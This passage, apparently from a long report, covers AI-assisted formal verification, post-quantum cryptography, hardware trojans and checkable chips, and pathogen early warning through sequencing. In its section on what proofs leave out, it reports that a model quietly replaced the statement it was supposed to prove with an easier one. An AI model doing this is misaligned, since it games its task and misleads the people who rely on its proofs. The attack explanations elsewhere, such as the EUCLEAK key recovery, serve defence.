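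This is far faster than the seL4 team could work, but the project is unfinished, and its page, *evm.asm*, warns people not to use it "for anything of value". Changes per day also can't be converted into person-years saved, because an agent can make many changes without getting closer to proving the theorem that matters.

Proofs can also improve software that is already in use. Engineers at Category Labs used AI to verify C++ code in software for another blockchain, Monad. According to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), AI models often missed bugs when they reviewed the code, but found them when they had to write proofs about it. Attempting a proof exposes bugs because the proof gets stuck wherever the code is wrong. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes a way to translate existing Rust cryptography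 into Lean, and a funded programme to verify the software behind the messaging app Signal. Runtime Verification sells this kind of work and hopes to take part in the programme.

Buterin's May 2026 essay, *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, argues that AI can write both the code and the proof, and that the proof can cover a system from end to end. End-to-end coverage matters because many of the worst bugs arise where two components meet, and people can rarely keep a whole system in mind. A user would then have to trust only the proved statements and the proof checker.

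Buterin doesn't expect this for all software. He thinks AI will produce a lot of careless code, and that software will split into a small secure core, which people verify very thoroughly, and sandboxed edges, which they don't. The cores would include operating-system kernels, Ethereum and, he hopes, most hardware. This is the HACMS design at lower cost, and it is realistic for components whose purpose is much simpler than their code, which can include cryptographic libraries and kernels. It probably isn't realistic for a hospital's records system, because a full description of what the system should do might be as long and error-prone as the program.

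### What a proof leaves out

Buterin's essay also collects failures of verified software. He says they happened because the developers either left part of the program unverified or forgot to specify something important.

| Verified software | What went wrong | Why the proof didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler (2011) | It produced an instruction with a number too large for its field | The model had no size limit, since its authors assumed a later tool would catch such numbers |
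| A version of CompCert for another chip (2022) | It wrote "and" where it meant "not and" | The step that prints the instructions was outside the proof |
| libcrux, signature software (2025) | It produced different keys and signatures on different machines | The code for some processors was unverified |
| libcrux, key-exchange software | A malformed message could crash it | The developers had not proved that it handles errors safely |

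None of these cases refutes a theorem, but users could have run into any of these errors. AI can make the specification problem worse by producing theorems faster than people can read them. Buterin once found that a model had replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. Somebody has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on. In *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, Hirai (2026) recommends programming languages that can be described in a few pages, so that more people can compare the definitions with what they know.

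Leaks through timing and power are harder to specify. A chip's electricity use varies slightly with the numbers it handles, and an attacker a few metres away may be able to recover a secret key by recording hundreds of thousands of encryptions. Proving that a system resists this attack requires a model of what the attacker can measure. In one common model, the attacker can observe only a limited number of points in the circuit, but real signals can also depend on how a value changes, which reveals something about both the old and new values. Flaws in the processor's design can also leak secrets from correctly written programs.

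A proof also cannot protect someone who has been deceived. If a caller persuades a customer to send money to a thief, the withdrawal program above still meets its specification.

### When the mathematics may fail

Proofs about cryptographic software have a further weakness, because they usually depend on an unproved assumption. Buterin describes a Lean theorem about a key exchange developed for Signal, which has since added other protection. According to the theorem, anyone who could learn the secret key by eavesdropping could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve. If somebody finds an easy solution, the theorem will still be true, but it will no longer be evidence that the key is safe from eavesdroppers.

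In late 2026 AI put two sets of such assumptions in doubt. One set underlies the cryptography that protects most of the internet. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased models. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Three days earlier the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, had told operators of national-security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography. British officials saw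 "no immediate threat".

The other set underlies the replacements. The main US post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their lattices have extra structure, which makes keys smaller but gives attackers something to exploit. In November Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), with 21 members from universities and industry, published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November.

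CIRG concluded that the attack doesn't threaten the standards at present. The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows slowly as the structured pieces of the lattice get larger. As a simplified comparison, suppose one attack takes 2ⁿ steps and another takes n^(log₂ n), where n is the size of a piece. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the first from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹², but the second only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Anthropic's attack grows in roughly the second way, but starts from an enormous number of steps. Against even the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks that are already impractical. The standards also keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding more pieces, so this slow growth doesn't carry over directly to their larger versions.

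CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and doesn't know whether improvements will make the real standards easier to break. It still recommends continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) also remains confident in its standards and wants organisations to move faster, starting with their most critical systems. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, so those lattices could serve as a less efficient fallback.

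Open standards let reviewers find weaknesses in a system before people depend on it. NIST's candidates for cryptographic standards are public, and in July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened one of them, a signature scheme called HAWK. HAWK's designers, who had known about the attack since June, withdrew the scheme within a day of the announcement. No production system was affected. HAWK had already survived two rounds of expert review, so AI can add to what human reviewers find.

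Openness also matters because the December weaknesses are secret. Outsiders have to take the NSA's word that the old cryptography is vulnerable, and the agency once promoted a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe contained a back door. Anyone can study the replacement, ML-KEM, without relying on the agency. Keeping the attack secret is reasonable while people are still switching, because publishing it would help attackers immediately and most defenders could not respond for months.

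An open library can speed up the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography just as it spreads a repair. One team adds the new method, and thousands of programs can get it through an update. This works well only if developers designed those programs to change methods easily. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats that ability as the real measure of readiness. Switching quickly is also risky because new cryptographic code is often buggy. The 2025 libcrux failure, for example, was in software for ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature method. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) discusses signing each message with both an old and a new method and checking both signatures, so that a bug in the new software is less likely to let a forgery through.

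Cryptographers were already arguing over such combinations in June 2026. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes a case for using ML-KEM alone. That case rested partly on the fact that no known attack did better by exploiting ML-KEM's structure at the sizes in use. This is still true after Anthropic's result, but it is much less reassuring. Combining ML-KEM with elliptic curves helps as long as the curves remain hard to break in practice. For the longer term, CIRG encourages pairing methods with different mathematical foundations and asks standards bodies to approve more of them, even if they are less efficient.

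Replacing old encryption can't protect messages already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read later, so every month of delay adds to what they may eventually decrypt. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027. Government timelines run from 2030 to 2035, and some small devices will be hard to migrate even by then. A contributor to a standards forum notes in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"* that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are too large for some very limited radio networks, where the older methods work well. If a manufacturer built the old method permanently into a device's chip, a software update can't replace it and the owner has to buy a new device.

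## Building hardware that its users can check

A proof that a program is correct assumes that the chip follows the program's instructions. If the chip contains a hidden circuit that leaks secret keys, thieves can take the keys even though the proof is valid. The essay *Trust Everything* notes that a hardware vulnerability usually cancels the assurances of open-source software and is hard to compensate for in software.

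Chips are also much harder to check than programs. Anyone can download an open program's source code, build it, and use short fingerprints called hashes to confirm that the result matches the file users receive. *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a talk at the 2019 hacker congress 36C3, points out that nobody can take the hash of a chip. Software running on the chip can't verify it either, because a tampered chip can return the same answers as an untampered one.

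A buyer therefore needs answers to three separate questions:

- Is the design open, so that outsiders can read it?
- Is the design sound, with no flaws that an attacker could use?
- Is the chip in this particular device the one in the design?

Publishing a design answers only the first question. Outsiders may still miss its flaws, and the device may contain a different chip.

### From a text file to a finished device

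Engineers start designing a chip by writing what the circuit should do in a hardware description language such as Verilog, where one line can describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers at each tick of its clock. A synthesis program turns this text into a netlist, a list of simple logic gates and the connections between them. Another program places the gates and routes the wires. This produces the physical layout, usually a GDS file, which consists of flat shapes sorted into layers.

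A factory turns the layout into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to build up the circuit on a silicon wafer. Other companies often cut up the wafer, package the chips, solder them onto boards and ship the finished devices. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps:

| Step | What an attacker could do | Open tools | What usually stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Hide a back door in the text | Simulators and free processor designs | Blocks bought from other companies |
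| Netlist | Corrupt the synthesis program so that it adds gates | Yosys | Commercial tools, which can cost over $1 million per user |
| Layout | Put an extra circuit in an empty space | OpenROAD, LibreLane | The factory's design rules |
| Fabrication | Change the masks or the chemical treatment | Published rules for a few old processes | Everything that happens inside the factory |
| Packaging | Swap the chip or copy its secret key | Very few | Test records and the loading of keys |
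| Delivery | Add a part or replace the whole device | Photographs of a genuine device | Who handled the device on the way |

Open tools now cover most of the design work. *blake2s hashing accelerator a solo tapeout journey*, an engineer's account of making a chip alone, says independent designers can now do so without going bankrupt, and credits free software, published manufacturing rules and shared production runs. The manufacturing rules come in a process design kit, which specifies, for example, how close together two wires can be. Three factories have open kits: GlobalFoundries for its 180 nm process, and SkyWater and IHP for their 130 nm processes. (Smaller numbers mean newer manufacturing processes, which make denser chips.) Gürkaynak points out in *End-to-end open-source IC Design* that most factories keep their kits secret. Design blocks bought from other companies can also limit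 how much of a chip its designers may publish.

A chip's layout file is hard to interpret without the process design kit. In *Reverse engineering an ASIC*, van Driel and Post worked out what a chip did from its layout file, for a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street. The file didn't show which layers were metal and which were silicon. They could tell from the gate names that the chip used SkyWater's process, so they looked up the layers in that process's documentation.

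### Malicious changes to a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture, and it can be very small. The A2 trojan, which Yang, Hicks and colleagues described in 2016, stores a little electric charge each time a program triggers a rare event. After enough repetitions in quick succession, the charge flips a switch that gives the program full control of the machine. Normal testing is very unlikely to set it off, because testers would have to produce the right sequence by chance.

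Some trojans leave the wiring unchanged. In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how a factory could insert a trojan by altering only the doping, the chemical treatment that determines how a transistor behaves. In a random-number generator, this change could make secret keys guessable while the numbers still passed standard tests for randomness. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how susceptible chip designers' ready-made gates are to trojans. It also cites a demonstration, in real silicon, of a trojan added to a finished layout, the form in which a factory receives a design.

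These are laboratory demonstrations, and there is little public evidence of criminals altering chips inside factories. Tampering during delivery is easier, and it has already happened. On 10 October 2026 Ledger, a French maker of devices that store cryptocurrency keys, confirmed that one affected customer's device contained an "unauthorized hardware implant". *Mt. Gox's Disgraced Ex-CEO Finds Redemption Exposing 'Spy Implants' in Ledger Devices* (Torpey, 2026) reports that an authorised reseller in Southeast Asia had sold it. Mark Karpelès, the former head of the failed bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, had been posting about such implants for weeks. He later said he had examined another, in a device bought at Singapore's airport. *Ledger Confirms How 'Spy Implants' Steal Crypto From Its Devices* (Torpey, 2026) reports that MediaMarktSaturn, which has about 1,070 electronics shops in Europe, stopped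 selling Ledger's devices.

The implants were extra parts, so every chip that Ledger put in those devices could have matched its design. Owners need to check the whole device, even if they bought it from an authorised shop.

### EUCLEAK, a flaw that nobody planted

A chip can also match its design exactly and still be unsafe. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on security chips made by Infineon. The best-known products affected were older YubiKey 5 devices, which people plug into a computer to prove who they are.

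These devices sign messages with a method called ECDSA. The device holds a permanent secret key *x*, and for each signature it picks a fresh secret number *k*. It then calculates

*s* = (*h* + *r* × *x*) / *k*

where *h* is computed from the message, and *r* and *s* are the published signature. (The arithmetic wraps around at a large known number, as a clock's does at twelve.) Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation and get the permanent key:

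*x* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

The device must therefore keep *k* completely hidden while it divides. Infineon's software did the division in steps whose timing depended on *k*. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals during signing, recovered *k* from the timing, and calculated the permanent key. A thief would need to take the device, open it and measure it for a few minutes with about €11,000 of equipment. The thief could then return it and keep a working copy of the key.

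The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications. Secrecy helped to hide it. Infineon didn't publish the software, so Roche first had to study it on a similar chip he could program himself. But certification laboratories normally see such code in confidence, and they missed the flaw too. Publishing the software would have let many more people look for the flaw, including academics who specialise in this kind of leak, but they might still have missed it.

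Comparing the chip with its layout would not have helped, because nobody had tampered with the chip. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, has switched to its own software in newer devices. Owners can't update the old ones, so anyone worried about the attack has to buy a replacement.

### Comparing a chip with its design

The best public test of whether inspectors can find altered circuits is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They used four real chips, one from each of the 28, 40, 65 and 90 nm generations. One team made 40 small changes to the chips' layout files to simulate trojans. This is a fair substitute for changing the chips themselves, because the inspectors were looking for any difference between the chips and the files. The other team exposed the circuits, photographed them with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the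 files.

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three on the 28 nm chip and none on the three older generations. The software raised about 500 false alarms while checking more than 1.5 million gates, or about one for every 3,000. At that rate, a person would have to review about 330 suspicious spots on a chip with a million gates, which is tedious but feasible.

The results are encouraging for anyone who has the layout and a good laboratory. But the trial covered only changes visible in the layout, so it doesn't show that inspectors would catch a doping trojan. The inspection also destroys the chip, though a manufacturer can inspect a sample from each batch and sell the rest.

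If a share *p* of the chips is altered and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, the chance that they see no altered chip is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table assumes that inspectors never miss an alteration in a chip they examine:

| Altered chips | Chips inspected | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5% |
| One chip in a batch of 100,000 | 300 | 99.7% |

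If inspectors recognise only nine out of ten altered chips, the 5% in the first row rises to about 7%. Sample size matters far more than a modest error rate.

Sampling works against an attacker who wants to tamper with thousands of devices, but it does very little to protect a targeted individual. A spy agency that wants one journalist's keys needs to alter only one device and get it to the journalist. Inspectors could destroy 300 others from the same batch and find nothing wrong. Buying at random from a shop makes such targeting harder, though the Ledger cases show shops can sell tampered devices too. A targeted person needs a way to check their own device and keep using it.

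### Looking through the back of a chip

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer who designs open hardware, developed a method for this called IRIS, short for "infra-red, in situ". Silicon is transparent to infrared light, which an ordinary digital camera can detect after a small modification. When a chip's packaging leaves its back exposed, as some kinds do, an owner can photograph the circuits through the silicon without removing the chip from the board.

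The images are blurry because of the light's wavelength. The smallest detail a microscope can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by twice the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it collects. With 1,000 nm light and an aperture of 0.5, the limit is about 1,000 nm. A memory cell on a 22 nm chip is about 300 nm across, so neighbouring cells blur together.

Huang's post *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) explains how the blurry image can still be used to set an upper limit on the memory in a block, even when the individual cells are invisible. If a block covers 100,000 square micrometres and each cell needs at least 0.1 square micrometres, the block can hold at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A computer can be designed to overwrite all its known memory when it starts, which removes any malicious code stored there.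 Code could still survive in undocumented memory, but the upper limit restricts how much of that memory there can be.

*Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023), also by Huang, lists additions to a chip that imaging through the back would probably reveal, such as an extra memory block of any practical size or extra circuits for sending data off the chip. The method could probably also show that somebody had regenerated a whole area of logic. A trojan made of a few gates, A2 or a change in doping could still escape detection. IRIS therefore makes wholesale substitution risky and forces attackers to use something tiny, which takes more skill and can do less.

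Many manufacturers instead give each chip a secret identity key. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes the process. The factory records a matching public key for each chip. Later, the chip signs a report on the software it runs, and a checking service confirms that the signature belongs to a registered chip. Users can run this check over the internet, and it detects cheap counterfeits. But the check would still pass if someone had added a trojan before the factory registered the chip, or soldered an implant next to a genuine chip. Users also have to trust whoever loaded the keys.

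*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that no single countermeasure is enough. It recommends combining several, applying the strictest checks to the chips whose failure would do the most harm, and having neutral organisations do the checking. A neutral laboratory could examine confidential layouts without publishing them, which would suit rival countries that want to verify each other's AI chips. This would help a targeted individual less, unless the laboratory could inspect that person's own device without destroying it.

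### What existing projects make checkable

OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, a small chip that checks whether a computer's startup software has changed. The nonprofit lowRISC leads the project with Google and other partners. Outsiders can read the circuit description and the chip's software but not the layout, so they have nothing to compare a finished chip with. The project provides much more evidence that the design is sound than that a given chip matches it.

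Secure elements are chips that store keys and resist physical attack. Most, including Infineon's, have closed designs. Tropic Square, a Czech company, sells one called TROPIC01 and has published much of its design for outsiders to examine. Trezor's Safe 7 cryptocurrency wallet uses TROPIC01 alongside a closed secure element, so a thief should have to defeat both.

Huang's Precursor, a pocket-sized device for private messages and passwords, guards against a dishonest factory by using an FPGA as its main chip. An FPGA is a grid of small general-purpose blocks that the owner can wire together by loading a file. The owner builds the processor from its source and can change where its parts go, so a saboteur at the factory can't know which blocks will hold the secret key. The FPGA itself is a closed product, though, and might contain a trojan that works wherever the key is. Precursor costs more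 than $500, and its processor runs at about 100 MHz, a small fraction of a phone's speed.

Huang's later chip, Baochip-1x, is faster and cheaper to produce in quantity. *Baochip-1x* (Posch, 2026) describes it as a "mostly-open" 22 nm chip for uses that need high assurance. Huang got it made by sharing a commercial chip. He agreed to advise the company developing that chip if it added a processor based on RISC-V, a royalty-free instruction set. The extra silicon cost almost nothing at 22 nm. The open project therefore got access to a modern factory without paying for production masks, which cost roughly $1 million or more at 22 nm. In exchange, some of the chip's supporting circuits stay closed.

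CHERI, a processor technology developed mainly at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, protects against flawed software rather than dishonest factories. Programs use pointers, which are addresses of places in memory, and on a CHERI processor each pointer includes limits on which memory it can be used to access. In the C password checker from the previous section, the processor would stop the program when a visitor's input ran past the eight bytes reserved for it. Programmers can keep most of their C code, but they have to recompile it, and pointers take up about twice as much memory. The FOSDEM talk *Sonata open source hardware and bitstream for evaluating CHERIoT* (2025) presents an open board on which engineers can try a version of CHERI for small devices.

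ElemRV is a family of small processors whose design is open from hardware description to chip layout. *ElemRV open source RISC-V microcontroller*, a talk by its developer, describes the processors as published under an open-hardware licence and lists IHP among the factories that can make them. IHP is a publicly funded German research institute with a small pilot production line.

| Project | What outsiders can read | How an owner can check the device | Main cost |
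|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Description and software | Identity key | Trust in the manufacturer |
| TROPIC01 | Much of the design | Identity key | Trust in the manufacturer |
| Precursor | Nearly everything except the FPGA | Build the processor and load it | High price and low speed |
| Baochip-1x | Most of the description | Infrared images | Small changes stay invisible |
| CHERIoT on Sonata | Board and processor | Build the processor and load it | A test board rather than a finished product |
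| ElemRV | Everything, including the layout | None that is complete, though a laboratory can compare samples | An old process and a small factory |

None of these projects lets an ordinary owner check their hardware completely. Precursor comes closest for someone willing to do the work. OpenTitan can protect far more people because it can go into ordinary computers without any effort from their owners.

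### Buterin's proposal for verifiable chips

In an essay published on 26 November 2026, less than seven weeks after Ledger confirmed the implant, Buterin asked manufacturers to publish their chip layouts so that investigators could compare real chips with them. He summed this up as "Not your silicon, not your keys", adapting a cryptocurrency saying about leaving coins with an exchange. Rivas (2026), in *Ethereum's Co-Founder Takes On Crypto's Next Security Threat. Who Is Vitalik Buterin?*, stresses that the essay is a proposal and doesn't claim that existing wallets are compromised. It presents IRIS as a promising method with limited resolution.

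The essay also explains to software developers how a chip is made. According to Basis Desk's machine-written summary, *Vitalik Buterin Details Open-Source Chip Design Stack* (2026), Buterin used Yosys and OpenROAD to turn a circuit that multiplies eight-bit numbers into a layout for GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process.

A manufacturer could publish its chip layout and still forbid anyone to copy it. Independent laboratories could then repeat the Red Team vs. Blue Team comparison on chips bought anonymously from shops. But a match shows only that the factory followed the layout, so this comparison would miss a back door in the layout itself. Investigators also need to trace the layout back to a readable description. Open tools are most valuable for this step because anyone can rerun Yosys and OpenROAD on the published description and see whether they produce the same layout, while only licence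 holders can try this with commercial tools.

Many manufacturers couldn't agree even if they wanted to. A layout made with a closed kit contains the factory's confidential designs, and often those of several other suppliers, each of which would have to give permission. Publishing the layout would also show a thief with a laboratory where on the chip to look for the keys. A well-designed chip shouldn't rely on hiding their location, but some secure elements probably do.

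Manufacturers could reasonably start by publishing infrared images of a genuine chip, with the purpose and size of each block marked. At a resolution of about 1,000 nm, such images would reveal little about a factory's gates, and owners could compare them with photographs of their own chips. This comparison could expose a swapped chip or a large added circuit, but would miss a small trojan. Photographs of the whole board could also expose implants like the ones in the Ledger devices.

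### Old factories, slow repairs and few customers

The most obvious objection to open chips is that they are decades behind closed ones. *Trust Everything* compares the open 130 nm processes to closed hardware of about 20 years ago and says people mainly use the results for education. To test how far the open tools can go, researchers at ETH Zurich put a design with millions of gates, able to run Linux, through the tools for IHP's process (Sauter, 2026). The chip, Basilisk, ran at 62 MHz at its normal voltage, while a phone's processor runs at several thousand MHz.

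More modest chips are also useful. In July 2026 Julia Desmazes sent off for manufacture what appears to be the first open-source chip for an Ethernet switch, the box that connects computers in an office. *Designing an Ethernet Switch ASIC* (Desmazes, 2026) describes a chip with three ports at 100 megabits a second, which is slow but enough for a few sensors or door locks. A chip that stores keys and signs messages doesn't need to be fast either, and chips made with older processes are easier to inspect. But open manufacturing is nowhere near good enough for phones, data centres and AI training, where users will have to rely on partial checks of closed chips for a long time.

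Slow repair is a bigger problem than slow processing. Tiny Tapeout (2025), which combines many people's small designs on one chip to share the cost, closed submissions for a run at IHP in March 2025 and expected the chips in February 2026. A designer who found a flaw the day after the deadline would have waited 11 months for the flawed chip and perhaps another 11 for a corrected one. Commercial production can be faster, but a software update cannot repair a finished circuit. It therefore makes sense to keep the fixed part of a security chip very simple, test it thoroughly, and leave anything likely to change to software. The move to quantum-resistant cryptography makes this especially important for new chips.

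Designers also have few factories to choose from. A small design on a shared run can cost as little as $100, which students can afford, but a product needs its own masks and a factory that will still be making the chip in ten years. Efabless, which organised shared runs on SkyWater's process, closed in March 2025. Designers who switch factories can keep the description, but they have to produce and test a new layout because each process has its own rules.

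Someone with a lot to protect can depend less on any one factory by using two devices with chips from different manufacturers and requiring both to approve each payment. If each device has an independent 1% chance of containing a trojan, the chance that both do is 0.01%. The chances are independent only if the owner also buys the devices from different shops, since one dishonest shop could tamper with both. This protection is available now and works with closed chips.

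Low demand may be the hardest objection to answer. Most buyers can't tell a checkable chip from an ordinary one, and they won't pay more for a check they don't intend to carry out. Public money has made up for some of the missing demand. The German research ministry paid for the chips in Tiny Tapeout's IHP run, and a Swiss initiative paid for the technical work that made the run possible. The first commercial customers will probably be cryptocurrency companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure, which can lose a great deal through one bad chip and can afford to pay a laboratory. If they require inspection in their purchasing contracts, manufacturers will have a reason to use packaging that leaves the back of the chip visible, and any owner with a modified camera could then inspect it too.

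## Detecting a new pandemic early and acting on the warning

Health officials looking for a new disease have nothing to compare it with, unlike chip inspectors, who can compare a chip with its published design. Most of the officials' tests detect only germs that scientists already know.

That limitation helped Ebola spread undetected in 2026. The virus began spreading in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in February, three months before officials declared an outbreak, as Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reports. Doctors mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Staff in the city of Bunia tested samples for Ebola, but the results were negative. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the most widely used local test, GeneXpert, detects only the species of Ebola virus behind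 most past outbreaks. A different species, Bundibugyo, caused this one. By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

GeneXpert machines accept only their manufacturer's test kits, so nobody else could adapt the machines already in the country to the new virus. This restriction is one of the strongest practical arguments for openness in biology. MSF Access, part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, wants funders to explore open machines that would run tests from other developers. An open machine could have shortened the wait for a local test, although laboratories would still have needed electricity, trained staff and evidence that the new test worked.

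### Diseases that clinics notice late

A clinic can raise the alarm only after infected people fall ill, seek care and get a test that detects the right germ. HIV spread for decades before doctors described AIDS in 1981, because infected people usually stay well for years. Suppose a virus makes people ill a year after infection, and infections double every two months. By the time 100 people have fallen ill, infections will have doubled six more times, to 6,400.

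The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group that began at MIT and is now called SecureBio Detection, was set up largely to catch such "stealth" pathogens. The group's *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* gives a faster-spreading version of HIV as an example. Someone might also engineer a virus to behave this way, and experts disagree about how much AI would help with that.

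The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is reassuring about beginners, but a trial of this size could miss a small effect, and the models tested are now well over a year old.

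AI may help people with some training more than it helps novices. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Wiblin (2026) that researchers hadn't really found evidence that AI helps novices, but were finding it for people in the middle, such as PhD students, who know enough to use the advice but still need it. On a test about why virology experiments go wrong, a model from early 2025 scored about 45%, while experts answering questions in their own specialities scored 22%. In August 2026, SecureBio's *Building a three-day early warning* reported that the best models now outscored every human expert the organisation had tested.

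A written test doesn't measure manual skill or access to materials and equipment, and DNA-synthesis screening is another obstacle for an attacker. SecureBio also builds detection systems, so it has an interest in people taking the threat seriously. But its results don't contradict the trial, which tested beginners with older models. Together, the evidence gives more reason to worry about small, trained groups than about lone amateurs.

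### What to sample and where

One sewage sample can cover hundreds of thousands of people, including those who never see a doctor, but a virus that infects the nose and lungs makes up only a tiny part of it. A nasal swab contains far more of such a virus but covers only one person. Kaufman and Rice (2024), in *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, compared the two methods at a cost of about $1 million a year. In their simulation, daily swabs were about twice as sensitive as weekly sewage samples for a virus that people shed as they do the Covid virus. Kaufman and Rice warn that they know many of the model's inputs only to within a factor of ten.

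Swabbing can detect a virus only if the programme swabs someone who is infected. The chance of that follows the same formula as the chance of finding an altered chip in a batch. When one person in 1,000 is infected, 500 swabs have a 39% chance of including a case and 3,000 swabs have a 95% chance. When one person in 10,000 is infected, 3,000 swabs have only a 26% chance.

Air samplers cover everyone who passes through a building and sample the air they breathe. However, viruses are very dilute in air, and the samplers miss people who stay away. They are most useful where a positive result can trigger an immediate response, such as more ventilation. A slow virus like HIV might be hard to find in sewage, noses or air, and SecureBio (2026) expects a complete system to need other samples too, with blood a high priority.

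A new virus from abroad is likely to arrive by air, so a plan for the US published by IFP, a think tank, concentrates on airports. Swabbing travellers at 20 airports would cost $44 million a year and detect a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers. Monitoring aircraft sewage at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a virus before it had infected 0.04% of travellers. McLaren (2026) points out in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* that detection depends heavily on how much other microbes obscure the virus. This favours aircraft sewage over city sewage, since human viruses make up a much larger share of it in SecureBio's early results.

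These percentages apply only to the people the programme monitors. If an outbreak starts in a region with few flights, many more people there may be infected before one of them reaches an airport. Eastern Congo has few flights and few sewers, so better clinics and tests would probably help more there than monitoring either.

### Targeted tests or metagenomic sequencing

A PCR test copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. It is quick and cheap, but it misses germs nobody thought to look for, and it can stop working when a germ mutates. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* describes how a small deletion in the Covid virus stopped some tests from detecting one of the genes they looked for.

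Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample. The machine produces short fragments of text called reads, and software works out which organism each one came from. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* describes a 2023 trial with about 300 million pairs of reads per sewage sample. Sequencing could show which viruses were present but usually couldn't recover enough of their genomes to track them. PCR could show their presence far more cheaply.

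PCR is therefore more cost-effective for detecting any virus that laboratories already know to look for. Sequencing is worth its cost because it can find a virus that nobody knows to look for. Once it has found one, laboratories can design a PCR test for it and run that test widely.

Another way to save money is to sequence only after another signal suggests a problem. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* models systems that start with patients' symptoms or readings from wearable sensors. These would cost less per discovery if the disease makes people visibly unwell, but they offer little protection against one that doesn't.

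### How much to sequence

The number of reads to expect from a virus depends on how many people are catching it:

expected pathogen reads = total reads × share of reads at 1% weekly incidence × (actual weekly incidence / 1%)

Weekly incidence is the share of the population that catches the virus in a week. Suppose a laboratory produces a billion reads, and one in ten million comes from the virus when weekly incidence is 1%. The laboratory can expect 100 reads from the virus at 1% incidence and 10 at 0.1%. The actual number varies by chance, so an alarm that requires at least five reads will go off 97% of the time when 10 are expected, but only 56% of the time when five are expected.

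The share varies enormously from place to place. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, a paper published in *The Lancet Microbe*, combined sewage data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. They then worked out the yearly cost of monitoring one site so as to collect 100 reads of a Covid-like virus before a given share of people had caught it. That share is the cumulative incidence. The table gives their results for the three studies that measured this virus:

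| Source of sewage | Covid reads per billion at 1% weekly incidence | Yearly cost, detection at 1% cumulative incidence | Yearly cost, detection at 0.01% | Cost at 0.01% with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 240 | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
| Southern California | 60 | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
| Ohio | 0.4 | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | Not tested |

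Grimm and colleagues attribute the differences to laboratory methods and to the sewers, where storm water can dilute human waste. A city planning a programme therefore needs to measure its own share before it sets a budget. The cost also depends on the type of virus. Detecting norovirus, which spreads through faeces, at 1% would cost between $52,200 and $141,000 a year, even with the Ohio method.

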